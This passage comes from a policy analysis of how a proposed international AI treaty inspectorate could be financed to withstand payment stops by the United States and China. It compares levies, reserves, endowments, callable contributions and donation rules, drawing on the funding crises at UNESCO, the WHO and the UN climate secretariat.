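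The treaty itself might cause the largest fall in revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax which sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, and that the base of a tax on computing power shrinks further as training becomes more efficient. A levy of 0.06 percent would not discourage chip purchases, but a ban on large training runs would. If the ban halved chip sales, the levy would raise 150 million dollars, while inspectors would still have to watch all the existing chips and would probably face more attempts to hide them.

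The simplest remedy is a rate that rises automatically when sales fall, within treaty limits. The European Coal and Steel Community could change its rate within such limits without asking governments. Doubling an AI inspectorate's rate to 0.12 percent would offset a halving of sales, and the buyer of a 50,000 dollar chip would pay 60 dollars instead of 30. A charge on installed chips or on tokens would also lose less revenue than a charge on sales under a ban on training larger models, since companies would keep using their existing ones.

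A levy also gives the inspectorate's managers a reason to want the industry to grow, which is awkward if they advise members on whether to tighten the limits. Members should therefore set the budget separately from the levy. Any surplus would first fill the reserve and then reduce the next year's rate, so a boom in chip sales would not give the managers more to spend.

### A levy for the Example inspectorate

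Suppose a levy replaced all contributions, and American designers paid 85 percent of it and Chinese chipmakers 10 percent. If both governments then forbade the payments, the inspectorate would receive 15 million dollars a year, less than one month of core work costs. With dues on the UN scale, it would still receive 174 million dollars from members other than the United States and China. In that case, a levy that falls mainly on American and Chinese companies would be far worse than ordinary dues.

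If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each collected 100 million instead, the inspectorate would keep its full income if Washington and Beijing merely lost interest. If one of the three gave in to pressure, the remaining 200 million would be just enough for core work. If two gave in, half the core work would be unfunded.

A smaller levy on top of ordinary contributions would be safer. Without the United States and China, members' dues fall 26 million dollars a year short of the cost of core work. A levy of about 0.005 percent, or 2.60 dollars on a 50,000 dollar chip, would close that gap if management cut all other spending at once. If 30 million of that other spending proved essential, the rate would need to be about 0.011 percent. In years when the United States and China paid their dues, the inspectorate could add the 26 million to its reserve, which would reach 156 million after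 six such years. Washington might still object on principle, but a dispute with three allies over 26 million dollars would be harder to justify. If Washington won, the inspectorate would lose the 26 million but keep the other members' 174 million.

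## Cover from other members and private donors

If the United States and China never paid again, a reserve would only delay the Example inspectorate's closure. The inspectorate would need 26 million dollars a year from other sources to keep its core work going, or 126 million to replace all the missing money. That money could come from other paying members or private donors. Three UN bodies have turned to one or both after losing American funding.

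### UNESCO

When Washington abruptly stopped paying UNESCO in October 2011, the agency never received 72 million dollars that it had already spent or allocated. It immediately used its working capital fund of 31 million and froze its programs, as Erlanger reported in *Cutoff of U.S. Money Leads Unesco to Slash Programs* (2012). It then cut its two-year budget for 2012 and 2013 from 653 million dollars to 465 million. This 29 percent cut exceeded the American share of 22 percent, probably because Israel had also stopped paying and the agency still had to cover the 2011 shortfall.

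UNESCO's head, Irina Bokova, opened an emergency fund that December. Within ten months she had pledges of about 70 million, roughly half of what Washington was withholding, but few new contributions followed. By late 2013 the fund had received 75.1 million, or 40 percent of the sum cut from the budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*.

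Qatar and Saudi Arabia gave 20 million each, and Norway promised another 20 million for education and sustainable development. According to a Reuters story on Skift, UNESCO could spend the emergency fund as it wished, but AAPA France, an association of English-language journalists in Paris, reported "various conditions" on the largest gifts. Spending cuts covered the rest. UNESCO left 336 jobs unfilled, about 15 percent of its staff, and reduced travel spending by 73 percent. A travel cut that large would severely damage an inspectorate's work.

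Gifts eventually replaced the American money UNESCO lost, but it took years. Voluntary contributions fell from 463 million dollars in 2010-2011 to 392 million in 2016-2017, then rose to 1.09 billion in 2024-2025, according to Goitsemang's *Review of management and administration* (2026), a study for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. UNESCO is now richer than before the stop, but donors tie about 85 percent of the gifts tightly to particular purposes. The gifts also pay for staff and statutory duties that dues should cover, and nearly half the personnel are consultants or on service contracts. Goitsemang warns that the agency could become a "project factory". An inspectorate run this way would have many inspectors on short contracts, visiting the sites that donors cared about.

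The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 with a plan to pay off a debt of 619 million dollars. It first asked Congress for 150 million for 2024, PBS reported. About half of that would have gone to current dues, so clearing the debt at that pace would have taken about eight years. Washington gave notice of withdrawal again two years after rejoining.

UNESCO has prepared better this time for what IGCC, a University of California research institute, calls "America risk". By 2025 the United States supplied only 8 percent of the agency's total budget, according to UN News (2025). The members have also lowered their total dues from 342.7 million dollars in 2026 to 267.3 million in 2027, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026). The remaining members are not covering the difference, which is what the United States and another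 departing member would have owed. But they did approve a one-off supplement of 31 million dollars, 8 million of which comes from the departing members' deposits in the working capital fund. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule for deposits.

UNESCO's oceanographic commission does work that includes helping countries prepare for tsunamis. If the departing members don't pay for 2026, it will keep its entire staff budget of 12.3 million dollars for 2026-2027 but have only 3.9 million for everything else, down from 9 million in the previous two years. An organization can keep all its staff this way and still do much less, so an inspectorate has to protect its travel and equipment budgets as well as salaries.

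### The World Health Organization

The WHO had a year's warning before the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It closed much of the gap by planning to do less, cutting its core budget for 2026-2027 from 5.3 billion dollars to 4.2 billion. Even after that cut, it was 1.7 billion short in May 2025, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*.

The 20 percent increase in the other WHO members' dues brings in 90 million dollars a year. That implies they paid about 450 million before and the American bill was around 127 million, so the increase replaced roughly 70 percent of the lost American dues. It did much less to make up for the lost American gifts. As at UNESCO, the other members did not take over the American share. The WHO calculated the 2026 dues with a "78% model", which apparently left out the missing 22 percent.

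Governments and donors pledged another 170 million dollars at the May meeting, Health Policy Watch reported. The WHO had 75 percent of the reduced budget by November, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO says still needs another US$1bil for next budget* (2025), and about 85 percent by February 2026, according to UN News (2026). The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the rest would be hard to raise.

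Tedros credited the higher dues with preventing something far worse. But according to the WHO, members had already agreed in 2022 to raise dues from 16 percent of the budget to half of the core budget by 2030-2031. Health Policy Watch reports that the WHO collects only about 70 percent of its dues and that members left more than 184 million unpaid for 2025. That is twice what the increase yields in a year, though the United States presumably owes some of it. Members will decide on the next increase in May 2027.

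### The climate secretariat

Within days of Donald Trump's 2017 announcement that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Michael Bloomberg's foundation and its partners promised to make up about 15 million dollars in lost American funding for the UN's climate secretariat in Bonn, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mike Bloomberg doubles down to ensure America will fulfill the Paris Agreement*. The money supported work with developing countries, outreach to cities and businesses, and information technology, according to UN Climate Change's *Bloomberg Philanthropies Supports Climate Action* (2018).

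Bloomberg made a similar promise in January 2025, the same week as Trump's second withdrawal order. The announcement named no sum, according to The Hill. That November the secretariat's head, Simon Stiell, said the foundation would fill the gap in the core budget, Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025) reports. Many other countries also had poor payment records.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a donor undertook to cover the whole American share. That share was only 7.4 million dollars for 2024, according to The Star's *Bloomberg philanthropy to cover U.S. climate dues after Paris withdrawal* (2025), and the Example inspectorate would lose nine times as much. The climate secretariat also has no power over Bloomberg's business, so nobody needs to worry that he is paying for lenient treatment.

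### Callable contributions

An inspectorate could ask its members in advance for callable contributions, sums that each promises to pay only if another member defaults. If it starts raising money only after a payment stop, every government has a reason to wait and see what the others give.

Member governments of development banks such as the World Bank pay in a small part of the capital they sign up for and promise the rest in case the bank cannot repay its bondholders. This callable capital helps the banks borrow cheaply, and the World Bank has never had to call it. If members made a similar promise to an inspectorate, its managers could not prevent a call by being careful, as a bank's can, because Washington and Beijing would decide whether to stop paying. Finance ministries would therefore treat the promise as a likely expense and bargain hard over it.

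The calls would fall on the members that pay 174 million dollars a year between them:

| What the call covers | Sum per year, million dollars | Rise in other members' bills | Japan's extra payment, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core gap, if management cuts on 1 January | 26 | 15 percent | 3.1 |
| Core gap, if management cuts at the end of March | 51 | 29 percent | 6.1 |
| Core gap, if 30 million of other spending proves essential | 56 | 32 percent | 6.7 |
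| The American share | 66 | 38 percent | 7.9 |
| The American and Chinese shares | 126 | 72 percent | 15.1 |

Governments might accept the 15 percent call in the first row, since they approved a larger increase, 20 percent, at the WHO. Nothing suggests they would accept the call in the last row. A 15 percent call would also cost members less than a 10 percent ceiling on any state's share, which would make the same members' annual payments 38 percent higher even if no state ever defaulted. But if the number of inspected sites grew as fast as the IAEA's did, and the budget grew with it, covering the core gap after ten years would require a call of about 30 percent.

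The inspectorate's auditor should issue the call, so that no vote can block it. If a large contributor had neither paid by 31 March nor given a reliable date, the other members would have to pay by the end of July, when the cash would run out at full spending. Some would pay late, because their parliaments would also have to approve the money. The treaty should treat an unpaid call as arrears, with the same penalties, and the reserve could cover the delay. A bank would also lend far more readily against a call on Japan or Germany than against money owed by the United States.

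Neither of the two large contributors should cover for the other. If the United States defaulted and all paying members shared its 66 million, China's bill would rise from 60 million to 77 million, or 26 percent of the budget. Beijing would probably refuse. If the smaller members covered the American share alone, China would still supply 20 percent. Without any cover, China's 60 million would be 26 percent of a smaller income, so calls on the smaller members also limit the influence of the large contributor that keeps paying.

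The greatest danger is that calls for extra money drive members away. If states owing a tenth of the 174 million left to avoid paying, the funding gap for core work would grow to 43 million. The call on the remaining members would nearly double to 28 percent of their normal dues, which might push out a few more. If calls were limited to 30 percent of a member's normal dues, governments would know the worst case before they signed.

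Calls should also expire, perhaps after five years. By then the members would have paid 130 million dollars for core work that the defaulters should have funded, and UNESCO's long wait for 619 million dollars suggests that they should not expect it back soon. They could then vote on whether to make the extra payments part of their ordinary dues. The decision would be much harder if the United States had withdrawn altogether, since the inspectors would have lost access to most of the world's known AI supercomputers and the other members would have much less reason to pay.

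### Replacing one dominant payer with another

A single government could cover the shortfall faster, but large donors tend to get something in return. China increased its contributions to UNESCO after the American withdrawal, and the Biden administration came to fear that Beijing had undue influence on the agency's agenda, The Art Newspaper (2023) reported. John Bass, a State Department official, said the American absence had strengthened China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US rejoins the UNESCO. What's China got to do with it?*. These officials had reason to stress the danger because they wanted Congress to pay for a return. But Nunes, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, also cites the view that the head of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, is always an American because the United States gives it so much.

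If Beijing offered the Example inspectorate 66 million dollars a year to replace the American dues, it would supply 126 million dollars in total, or 42 percent of the budget, as much as both countries together do now. Slightly more than half of that money would be a gift that Beijing could stop at any time. American officials would also see a rival paying for inspections of American data centers, which would give them a ready excuse to reject the findings.

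An AI company could afford 66 million dollars even more easily, but it could threaten to stop a yearly gift, so a single gift to an endowment would be better. A compulsory fee avoids this problem. A foundation such as Bloomberg's would be acceptable if its wealth did not come from AI, but many of the philanthropists most interested in AI made their money in technology, so the inspectorate would have to check what a foundation owns before accepting its money.

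### Rules on gifts

Daugirdas's rules, which Curl recommends for an AI body, address both kinds of dependence by requiring a minimum number of donors, capping each donor's share and limiting the conditions on donations.

Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied 40 million of the first 69 million dollars in UNESCO's emergency fund. If the cap had limited each donor to a tenth of that total, the fund would have lost at least 26 million dollars when the agency badly needed money. The managers of an inspectorate in the same position would be tempted to waive the cap, so the treaty should not let them.

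In Curl's example of limits on donor conditions, a donor may reserve money for vaccines but not for vaccines made in its own country. An inspectorate could accept a gift reserved for monitoring equipment and refuse one reserved for inspections in China. Curl says some governments also ban spending their donations in countries they have sanctioned. The inspectorate should refuse money with that condition, because it could keep inspectors out of the places that need them.

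The rules should also require that any payment from a member in arrears reduce its debt first and carry no conditions. Otherwise the United States could withhold its 66 million in dues and then offer 30 million for inspections of its choice, which would give it more control for less than half the price.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that published its preliminary report in 2026, shows that a new body can start without clear rules on donations. Germany, Japan and Spain fund it together with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that although the panel names its donors, it gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.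 They want it to publish those details, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and replace national donations with a pooled or ring-fenced fund, so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular finding.

Their criticism is fair, and an inspectorate that accuses governments of breaking a treaty would face much more suspicion than a panel that writes reports. But pooling achieves little with four donors, since each would know how much the pool depended on its money. It works only with a minimum number of donors and a cap. Even then, the inspectorate should spend gifts only on the 100 million dollars of work outside the core, so that a donor that withdrew could force it to cancel a training course but not an inspection.

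## Testing combinations of designs against a payment stop

Most of the designs described so far would keep the Example inspectorate's inspectors at work if the United States and China both stopped paying and nothing else went wrong. Most of these designs fall short, some by only a few weeks' pay, if management also reacts slowly and a few other members pay late. The endowment still works on its own, but it costs 650 million dollars. Two combinations also work. Over ten years that include a five-year joint stop, callable contributions backed by a reserve of 50 million dollars would cost the other members 159 million, while a 10 percent ceiling with a small reserve would cost them 678 million.

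### The packages and the rules

- **UN model:** the UN's shares, loss of the vote after two years of arrears, and a reserve of 22 million dollars, which is 26 days of spending.
- **Ceiling:** no state pays more than 10 percent, and there is no reserve.
- **Reserve:** the UN's shares and a reserve of 126 million.
- **Endowment:** the UN's shares and 650 million of capital that yields 26 million a year.
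- **Levy:** the UN's shares and 26 million a year from a chip levy collected in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.
- **Calls:** the UN's shares and a call of 15 percent on the other members, also 26 million a year, when both large contributors stop.
- **Ceiling with small reserve:** the 10 percent ceiling and the UN model's 22 million.
- **Calls with medium reserve:** the 15 percent calls and 50 million, or three months of core work.

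The test applies American, Chinese and joint payment stops of one, two and five years to each package. It assumes that reserves and endowments are full when the stop begins, and that prices and the number of inspected sites stay constant. It counts no income from the UN model's penalty of losing a vote, because the penalty brings in cash only if it ends the stop.

A payment stop can easily last more than a year even when nobody has decided on a stop. Schaefer (2026), in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, told Congress that the Trump administration had held back most payments to the UN system while it reviewed American memberships. The review was supposed to take 180 days, but after more than a year it had produced decisions on about a quarter of the organizations. Schaefer supports withholding as a tactic but called complete non-payment "very disruptive".

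For example, suppose the inspectorate has the 126 million reserve, both countries stop paying for five years, and management cuts everything except core work on the first day. Core work costs 200 million a year and the other members pay 174 million, so the reserve shrinks by 26 million a year. It falls to 100 million after the first year, 74 million after the second, 48 million after the third and 22 million after the fourth. By the end of the fifth year, the inspectorate is 4 million short and cannot pay its inspectors for the last week.

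### If only one country stops

Over a full year, every package pays for core work if only one of the two stops and management cuts at once. What differs is how much of the other 100 million dollars of yearly work can continue. The table gives the average for an American stop, in millions of dollars a year, if the inspectorate spends its reserve on that work:

| Package | One year | Two years | Five years |
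|---|---|---|---|
| UN model | 56 | 45 | 38 |
| Ceiling | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reserve | 100 | 97 | 59 |
| Endowment | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Levy | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Calls | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Ceiling with small reserve | 92 | 81 | 74 |
| Calls with medium reserve | 84 | 59 | 44 |

If China stops paying instead of the United States, the figures are up to 6 million higher because China owes less. Under the ceiling, both countries owe the same amount, so the results are identical.

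Spending a reserve this way is risky because the second country may also stop paying. Suppose the United States stops, the inspectorate with a 126 million reserve carries on as normal, and China stops a year later. The reserve is then down to 60 million, and core work lasts a little under three more years. If management had cut other work in the first year and saved the money, core work would have lasted almost seven.

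The yearly totals also don't show when money arrives, and late payments can make the UN model fail even if only Washington stops paying. If the United States pays nothing, China pays on 29 October and management doesn't cut spending until the end of March, the inspectorate needs about 16 million dollars to get through the autumn. The UN model's 22 million is enough for that. But if a tenth of the other members' money is also late, the inspectorate needs 34 million, and under the UN model the inspectors go unpaid for about three weeks in October.

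### How late the other members are

It is realistic to assume that a tenth of other members' dues goes unpaid. In October 2025, members other than the United States and China owed about 183 million dollars to the UN's regular budget, according to management figures in a UN meeting record. Assessments on all members for the year totaled 3.5 billion dollars (United Nations 2025), so three-quarters of the way through the year the debt equaled about 9 percent of these members' dues, although part of it dated from earlier years.

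A year later the total debt was 1.46 billion dollars, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). Legis1 puts the American share at 1.31 billion, so the other members owed about 150 million, or 8 percent of their dues.

The UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026) shows that 50 of the 193 members had not paid in full by 1 October. Many of the late payers are small states, which owe little of the money. In 2025 Russia, Venezuela, Mexico and Argentina together owed four-fifths of the 183 million. An inspectorate could therefore reduce the problem a good deal by getting payment dates from a few governments.

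### If both countries stop

The next table shows the money left after core work, in millions of dollars, with a minus sign for unpaid bills. In the mild case, management cuts all other work on 1 January and the other members pay on time. In the hard case, management makes the cuts at the end of March, and each year a tenth of the other members' money arrives a year late. For the endowment, the figures show the remaining capital, assuming it earns 4 percent above inflation.

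| Package | Mild, 1 year | Mild, 2 years | Mild, 5 years | Hard, 1 year | Hard, 2 years | Hard, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN model | -4 | -30 | -108 | -46 | -72 | -150 |
| Ceiling | 40 | 80 | 200 | -9 | 31 | 151 |
| Reserve | 100 | 74 | -4 | 58 | 32 | -46 |
| Endowment | 650 | 650 | 650 | 608 | 606 | 600 |
| Levy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -42 | -42 | -42 |
| Calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | -45 | -45 | -45 |
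| Ceiling with small reserve | 62 | 102 | 222 | 13 | 53 | 173 |
| Calls with medium reserve | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The UN model does worst. Its cash runs out in late August at full spending, in early October in the hard case and in late December in the mild case.

The hard case costs most packages about 42 million dollars, 25 million from the slow cuts and 17 million from the late payers. The loss occurs only once, because from the second year on, the previous year's late money arrives as the current year's is delayed. A package that only balances in the mild case never makes up the loss. The levy and the calls both fail in the first autumn for this reason, though either would work with a modest reserve. Raising the first call to the 30 percent limit would still leave a gap of 21 million.

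The design with a ceiling falls short by only 9 million dollars, or about two weeks of core work in December. Even a 10 million dollar reserve, which is on the IAEA's scale, would cover that.

If the late tenth never arrived, the calls with the medium reserve would run out in December of the second year. The endowment and the ceiling with its small reserve would still last five years. The table also leaves out the risk that one of the three governments collecting the levy gives in to American or Chinese pressure, which would lose the inspectorate almost 9 million a year.

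A stop in the inspectorate's tenth year would be harder to survive. If the number of sites grew at the IAEA's rate and the budget grew with it, the yearly shortfall for core work would be 72 million dollars under the UN's shares. The 126 million reserve would run out in December of the second year even in the mild case, and so would the combination of calls and the medium reserve. An endowment left to grow for those ten years would last about 19 more years. The ceiling would still leave 18 million a year to spare, because the other members' contributions rise with the budget.

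### Cost and speed

Cost matters most to the other members, since they pay for most of the protection. If a ten-year period includes one five-year joint stop and the debtors never repay anything, the ceiling would cost the other members 66 million dollars every year, or 660 million in total. The calls would cost them 130 million, all during the stop.

Calls are much better value if the only aim is to protect core work. The ceiling also leaves 40 million a year for other work during a stop, and it relies less on goodwill because governments would already have been paying the higher bill for years. A call requires extra money from parliaments just when the two most important members have stopped paying and some governments are wondering whether to stay.

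The table lists the packages from cheapest to most expensive for the other members over those ten years. The last two columns are judgments, explained below.

| Package | Cost to other members, million dollars | When the protection is in place | Would Washington sign? | Would Beijing sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | None, but chip companies pay 260 | After three governments pass laws | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
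| UN model | 13 | On joining | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve | 73 | On joining, or over five years | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Calls | 130 | First July of a stop | Probably | Probably |
| Calls with medium reserve | 159 | Reserve on joining, calls in July | Probably | Probably |
| Endowment | None if the two large payers fund it, 650 if the others do | On joining, or after decades | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ceiling | 660 | First bill | Probably | Probably |
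| Ceiling with small reserve | 678 | First bill | Probably | Probably |

The ceiling is the fastest to put in place, since it needs no money in the bank and no new laws on chips. The calls are nearly as fast, but a new inspectorate would learn only in its first crisis whether parliaments pay them. How soon reserves are ready depends on when members make their deposits.

The levy and the endowment are slow to raise money. The shipping charge has raised nothing since governments approved its draft in April 2025, and the Crop Trust had less than half of its target after 21 years. At the Crop Trust's pace, the inspectorate would have about 305 million of its 650 million after two decades.

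### What Washington and Beijing would sign

Washington currently uses unpaid dues as leverage, which these packages are meant to remove. Waltz (2026), in *Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz*, told a House committee in July that the United States would "use every cent the UN claims we owe" to return the UN to its original purpose. Schaefer argues that withholding dues has historically been the most effective way to impose budget restraint on the UN. An administration that agreed with Waltz and Schaefer would prefer the UN model, under which it could nearly halt inspections by withholding its dues.

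Washington would also have a reason to want the protection, because the same rules would keep inspectors in Chinese data centers if Beijing stopped paying. Each government would give up a way to pressure the inspectorate in return for its rival doing the same. Neither stood to gain anything comparable at the UN, whose main work is not checking on the other. The hardest judgment in the table is whether this gain would outweigh the wish to keep that leverage, which probably depends on how much each government fears the other's AI program when it signs.

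Of the designs that work, the ceiling is the one Washington would accept most easily. It would save the United States 36 million dollars a year, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has tied funding to caps on American rates before. Schaefer himself wants the United States to pay a smaller share of peacekeeping. But Washington rejected Palme's proposed 10 percent ceiling in 1985, when it valued the influence that came with a large share.

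The levy would be the hardest to win support for. Waltz told senators in April that Washington had "stopped" the shipping charge, and in July he listed fighting carbon taxes on ships and planes among his tasks.

Beijing would save 30 million a year under the ceiling, but it would have to set aside the principle that the scale should fully reflect each country's capacity to pay. A Chinese delegate stated that principle in the UN's budget committee, according to a United Nations record. By that standard China, the second-largest economy, should not pay the same as Japan. The levy would raise the question of Taiwan's status, and the endowment would require about 310 million dollars from Beijing, which has given nothing to the Crop Trust's endowment. The calls require nothing from either large contributor, so neither has a financial reason to refuse them.

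The countries that would have to pay for a 10 percent ceiling would oppose it most strongly. Developing countries in the Group of 77 called even the present ceiling a "fundamental distortion", although they accepted the scale. The bloc later complained that developing countries' combined share had risen markedly since 2000, and in October 2025 it pointed out that the only country benefiting from the ceiling owed more than half of the unpaid dues. These governments would be asked to extend the discount to China as well, for an inspectorate that would rarely visit them.

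A drafter could spare poorer members by charging the extra 66 million only to rich ones, as an earlier section suggested. Japan would already be close to the 10 percent limit, so most of the money would have to come from Europe, South Korea, Canada and Australia. If they refused, the best package would be the calls with a medium reserve, which would require 26 million a year instead of 66 million, and only during a stop.

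### What money cannot fix

These results hold only if inspectors can still enter the data centers. If a government refuses entry, no package works. Iraq kept UN inspectors out for almost three years even though they had money. Even with every salary paid, an inspectorate locked out for three weeks could miss nine forbidden training runs on a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips.

A reserve is also useless if the inspectorate has no authority to spend it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either founder could block the budget and leave the inspectorate with 126 million dollars and no legal authority to pay anyone. The treaty needs a clause, which would cost nothing to add, that keeps last year's budget in force until members agree on a new one.

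Curl warns that people too easily assume an international organization would succeed if it had more resources, and overlook obstacles such as a lack of political will and the fear that sensitive information will leak. An inspectorate that Washington suspected of passing chip designs to Beijing would lose its access no matter how it was financed.
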